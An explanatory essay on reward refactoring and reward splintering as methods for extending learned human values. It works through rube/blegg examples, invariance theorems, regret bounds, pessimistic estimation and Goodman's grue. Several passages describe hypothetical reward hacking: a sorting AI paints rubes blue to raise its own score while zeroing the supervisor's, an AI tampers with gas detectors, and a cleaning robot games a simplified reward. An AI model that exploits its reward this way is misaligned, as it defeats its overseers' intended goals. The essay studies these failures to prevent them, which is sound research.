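# Problems with reward refactoring as a way to learn human values

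## What reward refactoring is

Reward refactoring is a way of carrying a reward function over from one model of the world to a more detailed one, so that it gives the same scores wherever the old model applied. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, introduced it in 2020 as part of a larger proposal for getting an artificial intelligence (AI) to extend human values from familiar situations to new ones. The term is close in meaning to "refactoring" in programming, which is rewriting code without changing what the code does.

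A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system to collect as much reward as it can. They can write the rule for chess by hand, giving a point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody can write down the rule for looking after a patient well, so researchers often infer a reward function from people instead. People compare pairs of outcomes, label examples or demonstrate the task, and a program searches for a reward function that fits this data.

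A reward learned this way is based on people's judgments of particular situations, so it does not capture how much they value a property that was the same in all of them. Armstrong's example is an AI that learns from labelled cases to tell happy humans from sad ones. Everyone in the training data is human, so nothing in the data counts against replacing the humans with cheerful humanoid robots. The labels are all correct, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

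The AI may also change the terms in which it describes the world. In the slides of a talk, *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong lists some of the models physicists have gone through: Aristotle's elements and celestial spheres, Newton's forces and masses, curved space-time, and the operators of quantum theory. If a reward refers to total rest mass as Newton's physics understands it, and the AI then learns special relativity, something has to determine which quantity, if any, should take its place. Writers on AI safety call this kind of problem an ontological crisis.

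### Models and refinements

Armstrong wanted a definition of "model" broad enough to cover gas laws, causal graphs and the planning models used in reinforcement learning. He thought that all of these let you deduce some facts from others, at least with some probability. So he defined a model as M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, the properties you can distinguish using the model. E is the set of environments in which people use the model, each described by the values of its features. Q is a probability distribution over those environments and is used to make predictions. For sets of environments E₁ and E₂, Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that an environment is in E₁, given that it is in E₂.

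Armstrong's *Generalised models as a category* (2021) defines the first two parts. A feature is a label together with a set of possible values, such as "room temperature" with the positive numbers. It can lack a value (there may be no room) or have several at once. E is a chosen subset of all the combinations of values the features could take. For Newtonian mechanics, E has to leave out extreme speeds and energies, where the theory fails. Armstrong deliberately avoided referring to a true reality underneath the features, because neither people nor AIs have any special access to it.

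A refinement is a new model M∗ = (F∗, E∗, Q∗) that covers every environment of the old one and is at least as good by some standard of accuracy or simplicity. To make "covers" precise Armstrong uses a map, q. It starts from some of the new environments, the matched environments E∗₀, and takes each of them to the old environment it corresponds to. Every old environment must have at least one counterpart, and it may have many. To compare the two models' predictions, one translates questions about old environments into questions about their counterparts:

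Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of matched environments that q sends into E₁. M∗ is a refinement if Q∗₀ does at least as well as Q on the original environments.

The simplest example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas and works well for all common gases near standard temperature and pressure. The van der Waals equation corrects it for the volume of the molecules and the attraction between them, both of which vary from gas to gas. Armstrong's refined model adds the volume of one mole of the molecules as a new feature. (A full version also needs a constant for the attraction.) A litre of gas at standard conditions, which was a single environment in the old model, becomes several in the refined one, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. The map q discards the identity of the gas. E∗ also contains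 environments where the two equations differ a lot, such as a gas under heavy compression. These environments correspond to nothing in the old model.

### Carrying a reward across

Now suppose there is a reward function R on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ on the refined model such that, for every matched environment e∗,

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗))

Under this equation, a new environment in E∗₀ gets the score that R gave the corresponding old environment, which lacked the added detail. The litre of nitrogen and the litre of oxygen therefore both get the score of the litre of gas. The equation places no condition on environments outside E∗₀. It depends on R only through R's scores on the old environments, so two rewards that agree on all the old environments have the same refactorings. This observation is Armstrong's and may be called the invariance argument.

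Armstrong attaches no reward to his gases, but we can add one. Suppose a control system loses one point for each atmosphere of pressure in a tank. An engineer who believes the ideal gas law could write that rule in terms of pressure, or equally in terms of the amount, temperature and volume from which the law computes pressure. Near standard conditions the choice makes almost no difference. For a mole of carbon dioxide in 22.4 litres at 0 °C, the two versions disagree by about half a percent. If the same mole is compressed into one litre, the ideal gas law gives 22.4 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation gives about 19.8. The two rules now produce noticeably different scores, and we can't use the old scores to decide which rule to keep. A person would keep the one about pressure, because pressure bursts tanks, but that decision depends on knowing why anyone wanted the reward, which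 the reward function does not contain.

The half-percent error is a separate problem. Taken literally, the equation excludes a sensible successor to the old rule that is slightly off on the matched environments, so a usable definition has to allow small errors.

### Rubes and bleggs

Most of Armstrong's argument uses a toy example borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. A factory handles rubes, which are red, smooth cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs, which are blue, furred eggs that do. The old model has just two features, colour and texture, and Q is trivial: red things are smooth and blue things are furred. The refined model adds shape and glow. The old reward gives one point for each red object, which in practice means each rube.

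Armstrong describes q here as dropping the two new features, and he lets the refined model include odd objects such as blue cubes, with probability zero. Taken literally, this means a blue, furred, glowing cube would map to an ordinary blegg, whose old score was 0, so a rule that counts cubes would give it the wrong score and fail to be a refactoring. Armstrong plainly means the rule to be a refactoring, and it is one if the matched environments contain only normal rubes and normal bleggs, so the example should be read that way.

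On that reading there is a whole family of refactorings. Let "red" stand for 1 if an object is red and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the others. Then

a·red + b·smooth + c·cube + d·dark

is a refactoring of the old reward whenever a + b + c + d = 1. The proof takes a line. A normal rube has all four properties, so it scores a + b + c + d, which is 1; a normal blegg has none of them and scores 0. The weights need not be positive. There are non-linear members too, such as red multiplied by smooth. Here are four of the linear ones, with some objects that no one met in training:

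| Object | red | smooth | a quarter of each | 2·cube − red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The definition controls only the top two rows. The rules differ in the rows below, and the last rule would have an AI destroy red eggs.

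It gets worse if one allows any rule whatever. "Count the red objects, except for that one over there" is also an exact refactoring, provided that the object over there is new. With rules like this in play, adding one more perfectly ordinary rube to the world is enough to produce a disagreement. So Armstrong narrowed the field to natural refactorings. A natural refactoring is simple to state in the new features, and it only has to match the old scores approximately:

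R∗ ≈ R∘q on the matched environments

where R∘q means "apply q, then R". This deals with the gas problem and with the arbitrary exceptions together. It does so at the price of some vagueness, which Armstrong admitted. "Simple" might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that does the job, and "approximately" needs someone to pick a tolerance. He suggested treating naturalness as a matter of degree.

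Reward splintering occurs when a refinement leaves several natural refactorings that disagree about new situations. (Armstrong sometimes describes it as there being no single natural refactoring.) The disagreement must concern environments of non-zero probability, so adding detail does not by itself splinter a reward. For example, a refined model might distinguish red from reddish-purple and blue from bluish-purple. If every reddish object is still a smooth dark cube and every bluish object is still a furred glowing egg, all the natural refactorings agree about every object that can occur. But if there is a single furred rube among a billion normal rubes and a trillion bleggs, "count the red ones" and "count the smooth ones" give different totals. The reward has then splintered by the definition, though under an approximate version the splintering would be slight.

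### What the method was for

Armstrong's slides give the project's aim as "Automating extension of (moral) categories", and one slide uses the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person had strong preferences, but Armstrong calls them "underdefined". While Yugoslavia lasted, someone could hold all three loyalties without having to rank them. When it broke up, the loyalties conflicted, and even prolonged introspection in 1985 might not have revealed which one the person would put first.

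Armstrong thinks human values in general are like this. Moral realists hope to discover the correct morality and anti-realists hope to construct one, but nobody yet has one that an engineer could implement. People do have rules of thumb and some sense of which extensions of them are reasonable. He therefore proposed studying the step from one imperfect model to the next instead of measuring each model against an ideal final one. This is also less work, because a morality fit for the actual universe is easier to find than one fit for every possible universe. For example, if factory workers take most of the odd objects off the belt, the sorting robot needs a rule only for the ones they miss.

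He also complained that ideal reasoners can go through a crisis without detecting it. AIXI, a theoretical agent, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its observations. When the evidence moves it from classical to quantum physics, it shifts probability from some programs to others. But it does that after every observation, and nothing in the algorithm marks this shift as the one where the words in its goal lost their meaning. If we instead compare the old model with the new one and look for natural refactorings of the reward, we can see the problem as soon as two refactorings disagree.

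Detecting splintering was meant to be useful in practice. An AI that finds its reward splintering knows that it can no longer work out what people want from its training alone, so it can ask them or act cautiously until it knows more. Armstrong separates two situations in which this might happen. In the first, people know what they want and the AI has missed it. For example, someone who asks a robot to put one Lego block on top of another will say at once that flipping the block over does not count. In the second, people don't know what they want either, and asking them more questions will not be enough because they have no settled preference to report.

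### From model splintering to concept extrapolation

The definitions come from two posts of August 2020. *Model splintering* opens the sequence that Armstrong later assembled as *Generalised models*. The other is a shorter technical post, which now has a notice saying that a later post has mainly superseded it. The later post is almost certainly *Generalised models as a category*, which the technical post links to. There Armstrong replaces the map q with a more general relation between environments, which can link many to many. No set of environments may have more probability than the set of all environments it is linked to. A refinement becomes the special case in which the relation works like q. *Generalised models as a category* doesn't cover rewards, so the 2020 definitions are still the ones to use for refactoring and splintering. Armstrong was lukewarm about the new formalism. When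 a reader offered to develop it, he replied that he would work on the practical questions first and then see whether the formalism helped with them.

By 2022 Armstrong was using different terms. In a post written with Rebecca Gorman, he used "model splintering" for features and concepts breaking down in the move from one world-model to another, and "value splintering" for a goal becoming invalid as a result. Concept extrapolation extends a concept learned in one setting to a more general one, and value extrapolation does this for a value or a goal. One of their examples is an AI whose reward depends on readings from detectors that measure a gas in the atmosphere. If the AI tampers with the detectors, the readings no longer track the gas, and someone has to specify whether the reward was about the readings or the gas. These definitions no longer use the term "refactoring", which refers to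 an exact relation between two reward functions that one can check. "Extrapolation" instead refers to a task, without specifying what would count as doing it correctly.

A reader of the post with Gorman asked how splintering differs from underspecification, the machine-learning term for a training process that could have returned many different predictors with about the same error. The rube table is only a case of underspecification. Armstrong adds a comparison between two models, which matters when the new model has features that the old one lacked.

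Even that boundary is not sharp. A reader of the 2020 post objected that a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs leaves its training distribution when it is shown a white cat, yet its features don't change. To the reader, this seemed a different problem from a system revising its picture of the world. The reader argued that preventing the first would mean watching the classifier's surroundings, while preventing the second would mean changing how the system learns. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the host Daniel Filan asked a similar question, whether the idea covers only discoveries about how the world works or also a trip to a slightly unfamiliar place. Armstrong answered that these lie on a continuum. His definitions support this, since a refinement may add environments, features, or both.

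Armstrong and his colleagues later tried the idea in CoinRun, a simple video game. In 2026, he returned to the problem in a series of posts, giving it yet another name, value generalisation.

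## The invariance argument and its limits

An AI can learn the wrong reward function and still score every training example correctly. Armstrong described a case in which this does no harm, and he gave the general reason, the invariance argument, in a footnote. The wrong reward and the right one have the same refactorings, so it should not matter which one the AI learned. The premise is a theorem, but the conclusion holds in fewer circumstances than Armstrong's example suggests.

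### The proof and the example

Let R and R′ be rewards on the old model with R(e) = R′(e) for every environment e in E, and let R∗ be a refactoring of R. Take any matched environment e∗. The map q sends it to an environment in E, where R and R′ agree, so

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) = R′(q(e∗))

and R∗ is a refactoring of R′ too. Swapping R and R′ gives the other direction.

Conversely, if R and R′ share even one refactoring R∗, they agree on every old environment e, because e has at least one counterpart e∗ and so R(e) = R∗(e∗) = R′(e). Two rewards therefore share all of their refactorings or none, and they share none if they disagree about even one old environment.

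The theorem extends to natural refactorings if simplicity is a property of R∗ alone, because the other condition, R∗ ≈ R∘q, depends on R only through its scores. It does not extend if "simple" means "a small edit to the formula for R", because two very different formulas can give identical scores on E.

Armstrong's example returns to the factory with its rubes and bleggs. A human supervisor labels the training objects by colour alone. The AI has better sensors and no idea which features it may ignore, so it tracks colour, texture, shape and glow. It ends up with this reward:

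cube + 0.5·smooth + 0.5·dark − red

A rube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a blegg scores 0, so the formula fits the labels perfectly, even though it gives the wrong sign to colour, the only feature the supervisor looks at.

After training, the AI comes across objects whose colour is all it can see. It has also learned the distribution Q, under which every red object is a smooth dark cube, so it infers the three hidden features from the colour and correctly gives the red object a score of 1. By the same reasoning, it correctly gives a blue object 0.

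The negative weight on colour is harmless here because an object's colour never changes without the features correlated with it changing too. An object that goes from blue to red loses one point for colour but gains two for those other features, so its total rises by one. As long as the correlations hold, we can infer little from the weight on a single feature about how the AI will treat objects with that feature.

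### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem only narrows the reward function down to a set, whose members can differ in any way outside the matched environments. It allows two AIs to learn rewards that both fit the training labels, even though one might go on to count red objects and the other to count cubes. Choosing among these rewards requires another criterion, such as a preference for simple rules.

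Armstrong's shorter technical post obscures this. It imposes the equation R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) on every e∗ in E∗, but q covers only the matched environments, so the equation is undefined for the rest. Extending q to all of E∗ would repair this, but R∘q would then be the only exact refactoring, and the invariance argument would determine every score. Every new environment would also have an old counterpart, so the AI could never meet anything the old model had left out. Armstrong must therefore have meant the version in the main post, which imposes the equation only on matched environments.

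The protection also lasts for only one refinement. Suppose an AI trains where all red objects are cubes and all blue ones are eggs. It then moves to a place where colour and shape vary independently, but at first it tracks only colour. "Count the red objects" carries over naturally, and does so again when the AI later starts to track shape. The AI saw no ambiguity at either step. But if it had gone straight from the training model to the final one, it would have found two natural candidates, red objects and cubes. Armstrong used this example to argue that an AI should look for splintering from its training model and not from its latest refactoring. The converse above also supports this, because if two AIs make different choices at one step, their rewards disagree about some environment in what is now the old model, and they have no refactorings in common at the next step.

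Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put arguments of this kind into a general form. They treat a source of data as a function f of the true reward, and the thing someone wants to compute from the reward as another function g. No amount of the data can separate two rewards with the same f. That ambiguity is harmless for the purpose at hand exactly when

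f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′)

for every pair of rewards. In the invariance argument, f is the list of scores on the old environments and g is the set of refactorings. The condition holds, since anyone with the scores can work out the set. Now let g be the best action in a new situation. "Count red" and "count cubes" have the same f, but they recommend different actions as soon as someone can make a blue cube. People who build an AI mostly care about its actions, so this second g is the one they need.

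Some differences between rewards are harmless even by that standard. Skalse and colleagues discuss potential shaping, in which the designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the rate at which the agent discounts future reward. For example, a delivery robot might gain a bonus as it nears its destination and lose it if it turns round. Over a whole route the additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting point, so the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) stays the same in every environment. An AI that learned a shaped version of the right reward will still behave well despite the error, but the error in the rube formula is not of this kind.

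### When the AI extends its own formula

Armstrong's AI moves to the larger environment without ever working out the set of refactorings. It extends its reward "in the obvious way", which means applying the same formula to the new objects, so the extended reward depends heavily on the formula.

A blue, smooth, dark cube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 2, twice as much as any rube. If the AI only sorts what comes down the belt, the only harm is one wrong label for each odd object. But if it also has blue paint, it can paint a rube blue, which raises the rube's score from 1 to 2 by the AI's formula and lowers it from 1 to 0 by the supervisor's. With a hundred rubes on the belt, the AI can double its own total to 200 while reducing the supervisor's from 100 to 0, and no test on ordinary rubes and bleggs would have revealed this risk.

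Formulas that agree perfectly in training can disagree by any amount elsewhere. For example, 101·cube − 100·red also gives 1 to every rube and 0 to every blegg, but it gives 101 to a blue cube.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves something similar about optimisers in general. Its agent maximises the expected value of a proxy reward. Unless the proxy contains an extremely large number of bits of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe and does worse than a policy that ignores the proxy. The paper also proves that, for any number of bits, some proxy of that size improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The factory example has the same pattern, since the AI is useful as a sorter but ruinous when it has paint. These theorems are about a mathematical model, so they do not establish whether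 any particular system is "sufficiently capable" in this sense.

### When the old correlations weaken

The colour-only example can fail even if no objects are painted. It depends on red objects still being smooth dark cubes, which may not be true in the larger environment the AI has now moved to.

Suppose the other three features occur together in 70% of red objects and 30% of blue ones, and the remaining objects have none of them. The correlation is weaker but still in the same direction.

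| Object | Share of its colour | Learned formula | Count red | Count cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth, dark cube | 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 30% | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, furred, glowing egg | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average red object | | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average blue object | | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

An AI that sees only colour now expects 0.7·1 + 0.3·(−1) = 0.4 from a red object and 0.3·2 + 0.7·0 = 0.6 from a blue one, so its preference has switched from red to blue. Supposing that the supervisor cared about shape all along doesn't justify the switch, because counting cubes also favours the red object, as does counting smooth or dark objects. Every rule based on one feature ranks the two colours in the opposite order to the AI.

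If the three features accompany a fraction p of red objects and a fraction p′ of blue ones, the formula gives 2p − 1 to red and 2p′ to blue. Red scores higher only if p − p′ is more than 0.5. The difference was 1 in training, but it is 0.4 in the table.

The AI goes wrong here when it updates Q to the true frequencies, which is the sort of improvement that a refinement is supposed to bring. If it kept its old and now false belief that every red object is a cube, it would still sort correctly by colour.

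Skalse and colleagues proved how severe this problem can be when an AI learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. Many kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, reveal at best the average reward of each action under the training environment's probabilities. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal chances, and the true reward is 1 either way. A learned reward of 101 for A and −99 for B has the same average, so the data cannot rule it out. If the chance of A changes, the action's true value is still 1, but its value under the learned reward becomes 21 when the chance is 60% and −19 when it is 40%.

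Their theorem is that, whatever values we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward that fits the training data perfectly will produce them. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome as well as on the action. It also establishes only that such rewards exist. A learning program that favors simple rules might never arrive at 101 and −99, but then the safety would come from that preference rather than from the data.

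Armstrong's premise is stronger than this. His two rewards agree on each old environment separately, so if A and B were both old environments with known scores, those scores would rule out the reward with 101 and −99. Anyone using the invariance argument therefore has to check that the data determined the individual scores and not just their averages.

### Low training error and high regret

So far the learned reward has matched the intended one exactly in training, but in practice the match is approximate. The argument still holds for one kind of approximation, where the error is small on every old environment. If R and R′ differ by at most s on every old environment, and R∗ matches R∘q to within t, then R∗ matches R′∘q to within s + t.

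The invariance argument requires the error to be small everywhere, but training makes it small only on average. The average weights each situation by how often it came up, so it can be small even when the error in a rare situation is large. Suppose that one training object in a million was a blue, smooth, dark cube, that all the others were ordinary rubes and bleggs, and that the AI still has the formula with colour backwards. The AI is wrong by 2 about that cube and right about everything else. Its mean squared error is 4 in a million, and the square root of that is 0.002, which most engineers would be very happy with.

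If the AI now chooses what the factory makes, it will make only blue cubes, expecting 2 points for each. The supervisor gets 0 for each, when 1 was available. A policy's regret is the difference between the most intended reward it could have earned and what it did earn. Here the regret is 1 per object, the entire value of the factory. Making blue cubes rarer in training can bring the training error as close to zero as we like without changing the regret, so low training error alone does not guarantee low regret.

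To get a guarantee we need to know how far the AI's behaviour takes it from the training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work this out for language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers train a reward model on people's judgments of a model's answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. As it improves, it writes answers unlike those that people judged. For a given policy, they bound the gap between its value under the learned reward and its value under the intended one:

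gap ≤ C·√L

L is the mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution. The coverage factor C is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each situation's probability under the policy to its probability in training. If the policy's distribution matches the training distribution, C is 1.

In the factory, the policy makes only blue cubes, so the ratio is a million for those and zero for everything else. The average of its square is a million, and C is 1,000. The bound is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2, which is exactly the gap between the 2 points the AI expected and the 0 the supervisor got, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Tang and colleagues state their result for rewards between 0 and 1, but the step of the proof used here does not need that range.

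The bound requires C to be finite, so the training data must give nonzero probability to everything the policy does. If no blue cube appeared in training, L is zero, C is infinite, and there is no bound. This is the situation in Armstrong's example, where there is perfect agreement on the old environments but the new ones lie outside the training data.

A bound on the gap also bounds regret. Suppose the AI picks the policy that looks best under the learned reward. The learned reward overrates that policy by at most C₁√L and underrates the truly best policy by at most C₂√L, where C₁ and C₂ are their coverage factors, so regret is at most (C₁ + C₂)√L. If every situation has at least a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training, no coverage factor can exceed 1,000, and regret is certain to be below 0.1 once √L is below 0.00005. In the factory, √L was forty times that threshold. Under these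 conditions, a low enough training error guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the rarest training situation that the optimiser can reach.

Staying close to familiar behaviour gives a much better guarantee. If the policy never produces anything more than four times as often as the training data did, C is at most 2. This is one reason why engineers usually penalise a language model for drifting away from the version it started as. But Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a factor for the answers and a factor for the prompts, and the penalty can limit only the first, because users choose the prompts. Engineers also can't look up L, because it measures error against the intended reward, which people's comparisons do not normally reveal.

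*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also bounds regret using an error term, measured on labelled data, and a coverage factor. The error term is zero when the learned and intended rewards agree wherever people supplied labels, which is roughly the premise of the invariance argument, but the coverage factor can still be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore focuses on choosing labels that cover the cases optimisation is likely to lead the model to.

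More data of the same kind may not help. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features, learned from noisy comparisons between pairs of actions. The standard estimate of the weights converges as comparisons accumulate, if its error is measured only in the directions that the comparisons tested. Yet they prove that, for one choice between four actions and one way of sampling the comparisons, an AI that takes the action with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it learns from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains how such failures happen. When the data contains few samples of an option, chance alone can make its estimate the highest, even if another good option has plenty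 of samples. An optimiser that relies on the estimates then picks the option with few samples.

In the same four-action problem, an AI that scores each action at the low end of its plausible range does much better, and its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a general guarantee for this pessimistic method that requires the data to cover one good policy well, whereas the ordinary method needs data covering every policy the AI might choose. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a similar guarantee and also assumes that the model can represent the true reward. The factory meets both conditions. Rubes are common in training and score 1 under every refactoring, whereas a blue cube scores 0 under "count red". An AI that judges each object by its lowest score under the four single-feature rules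 would make rubes, and the supervisor would be satisfied.

Engineers can also change what training optimises. Goal misgeneralisation is when an AI competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when a change of environment separates a proxy from the true goal, a policy that was nearly optimal in average reward during training can misgeneralise, but a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case expected regret cannot. In the factory example, if one batch in a million contains blue cubes, an AI that ruins every such batch loses about a millionth of its average reward, but its worst-case regret is as high as it could be. The guarantee requires someone to include the blue cubes among the cases considered and score them by the intended reward, so it does not cover features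 that nobody thought to vary.

### What survives

The invariance argument does show that redescribing familiar situations is harmless. Suppose the factory replaces its colour camera with a shape sensor, or its AI starts to describe objects in terms that no human would recognise. As long as the belt carries only ordinary rubes and bleggs, any reward that scored them correctly before has a successor that scores them correctly under the new description, and it doesn't matter which of the matching formulas the AI chooses. The labels have to be right to begin with, because if a reward matches wrong labels, its successor will repeat the mistakes.

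Armstrong imagines two AIs that each track two of the factory's features, with none in common, and agree about every object in training. He adds that when both move to a fuller model, they will also agree about whether the reward has a natural refactoring there. This follows from the theorem if simplicity does not depend on the formula each AI started with, because two AIs with the same set of refactorings will find the same disagreements within it. An AI that had learned colour backwards could therefore discover that blue cubes are contentious just as well as one that had learned to count red objects, but only if it compares the refactorings with one another instead of extending its own formula. It would still have to decide what to do with blue cubes.

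## Choosing one refactoring among many

An AI that has worked out its refactorings needs a way to choose among them. Armstrong's criterion is naturalness, which mostly means being simple to state in the new features. In the factory example, "count red", "count smooth", "count cubes" and "count dark" tie because each uses a single feature. Giving a quarter of a point for each feature might be the fairest way to treat odd objects, but that rule is longer than any of the four. So simplicity doesn't determine what a blue cube is worth. Armstrong needed it only to exclude absurd rules, so that any remaining disagreement would be worth taking seriously.

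### Gruesome colours

Armstrong compared the rule "count the red objects, except for that one over there" to grue, a colour word that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

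We can do the same in the factory by calling an object "bled" if it is red and was in the training set, or if it is blue and was not. "Count the bled objects" gives 1 to every training rube and 0 to every training blegg, so it is an exact refactoring of the old reward. An AI that adopted it would sort everything backwards as soon as it was deployed.

Goodman argued that whether a word like "bled" seems artificial depends on which words you start with. If you start with "red" and "blue", you have to mention training to define "bled". But let "rue" mean blue in training and red afterwards. Someone brought up on "bled" and "rue" would have to define a red object as one that is bled if it was in training and rue if it was not, so "red" would seem artificial to them.

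We can't always choose between vocabularies by looking at the probabilities, Q. In a shorter post, *Technical model refinement formalism*, Armstrong says the point of having features is to make Q simple to express. Twisting only the colours makes Q more complicated, because bled things are smooth in training and furred afterwards. But if we twist all four features, so that each swaps places with its opposite when training ends, the twisted features still go together perfectly, and we can state that law as briefly as before. As long as rubes and bleggs are equally common, Q looks the same in both vocabularies. The definition of a feature doesn't help either, because it consists only of a label and a set of possible values. Armstrong notes that the temperature of a room and the frequency of a light are identical as sets.

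Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have a history of using to make predictions. People have used "green" this way for centuries and have never used "grue", so "green" is the better word to extrapolate with. This helps an AI only if it uses our words. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a design in which people assign only the reward and the AI creates and updates its own features, so the AI also creates the vocabulary in which it measures simplicity.

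This matters even for features less contrived than "bled". In Armstrong's example, a new feature could be either "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperature". Suppose the training data for the gas tank all came from tanks at 0 °C, or 273.15 kelvin, and the AI then learns to track temperature. One possible refactoring keeps the old score, R, and subtracts a point for each degree away from standard. An AI whose feature is the divergence D can write this as R − |D|, but an AI whose feature is the temperature T has to write R − |T − 273.15|, which is longer because it has to include the standard temperature. The AI with the divergence feature will therefore be more likely to conclude that unusual temperatures are bad.

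An AI could measure simplicity in human terms instead. Armstrong's *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* starts from a simplified story in which people get used to operating in the world long before they learn Bayesian reasoning, and need a mental apparatus to cope. The rule "count the bled objects" would be long in the vocabulary of that apparatus. But the information that excludes the rule would then come from people, and someone would have to give it to the AI.

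Some exceptions are correct even in human terms. One reader of Armstrong's original post imagined a factory manager who keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case to show visitors. The sorting robot should leave them alone, so its reward should contain the clause "except for that one over there", which a strong preference for simple rules would discard.

### What the theorem on description length rescues

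The usual measure of simplicity is K_L(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x in a chosen programming language L. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, describes how to turn this kind of idea into probabilities. One adds an end-of-string symbol to a language, draws symbols at random until that symbol comes up, and keeps only the strings that describe exactly one situation. The probability of a situation is then the chance that a random string, among those kept, describes it.

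This heavily penalises extra clauses in rules. If there are 31 letters and an end marker, all equally likely, each extra letter makes a description 32 times less probable. Adding a ten-letter exception to a rule therefore makes it about a million billion times less probable. If everyone agreed on L, this would be enough to reject clauses like "except for that one over there".

A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages L and L′ there is a constant c such that, for every x,

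|K_L(x) − K_L′(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for L′ written in L. Any program in L′ will run in L if you put the interpreter in front of it, so the shortest L program is longer than the shortest L′ program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The theorem is useful for very complicated objects. If two things differ in description length by millions of bits and the interpreters are only a few thousand bits long, all these languages will rank them the same way. Natural refactorings, however, are short by design. "Count red" and "count bled" might differ by a few dozen bits in our language, a difference easily small enough for a change of language to reverse.

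Defenders of these priors also reply that priors from different languages make increasingly similar predictions as data comes in. That is also a theorem, but it concerns predictions of data that will eventually arrive. Suppose "count red" starts out a thousand times more probable than "count bled". Both rules fit every training label perfectly, so by Bayes' rule no label changes the ratio. After a million labels the odds are still a thousand to one for "count red", or a thousand to one for "count bled" if the prior comes from the twisted language. A single label on a new rube would settle which rule is right, but we are assuming that nobody has supplied one.

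These priors are also hard to use in practice. No program can compute K_L in general, and computable approximations to the priors don't always converge on each other. Trained neural networks tend to favour some simple rules over complicated ones, but their architecture and training determine what counts as simple.

### Simple rules and reward hacking

Suppose everyone does agree on a language. A simpler version of a reward can still be a dangerous substitute for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

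J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the first reward function, and J₂(π) is its expected total reward under the second. An AI that switches between these policies to get more of one reward gets less of the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It gets a fixed reward for each room and chooses which rooms to clean. Two obvious ways to simplify its reward are to leave out some rooms or to ignore small differences between them.

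| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Simplified value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen |

Rewarding only the attic is the simplest rule, and it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude, roughly, that a reward can omit details as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single one that remains. Checking this requires already knowing the true reward.

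Even the safe rows are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the third row, for example, the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 2 under the true reward and 1 under the simplified one. If the robot instead cleans the attic and the bedroom with a 60% chance each, this is worth 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 under the true reward and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 under the simplified one. The pair is therefore hackable, because the second policy is better than the first under the simplified reward but worse under the true one.

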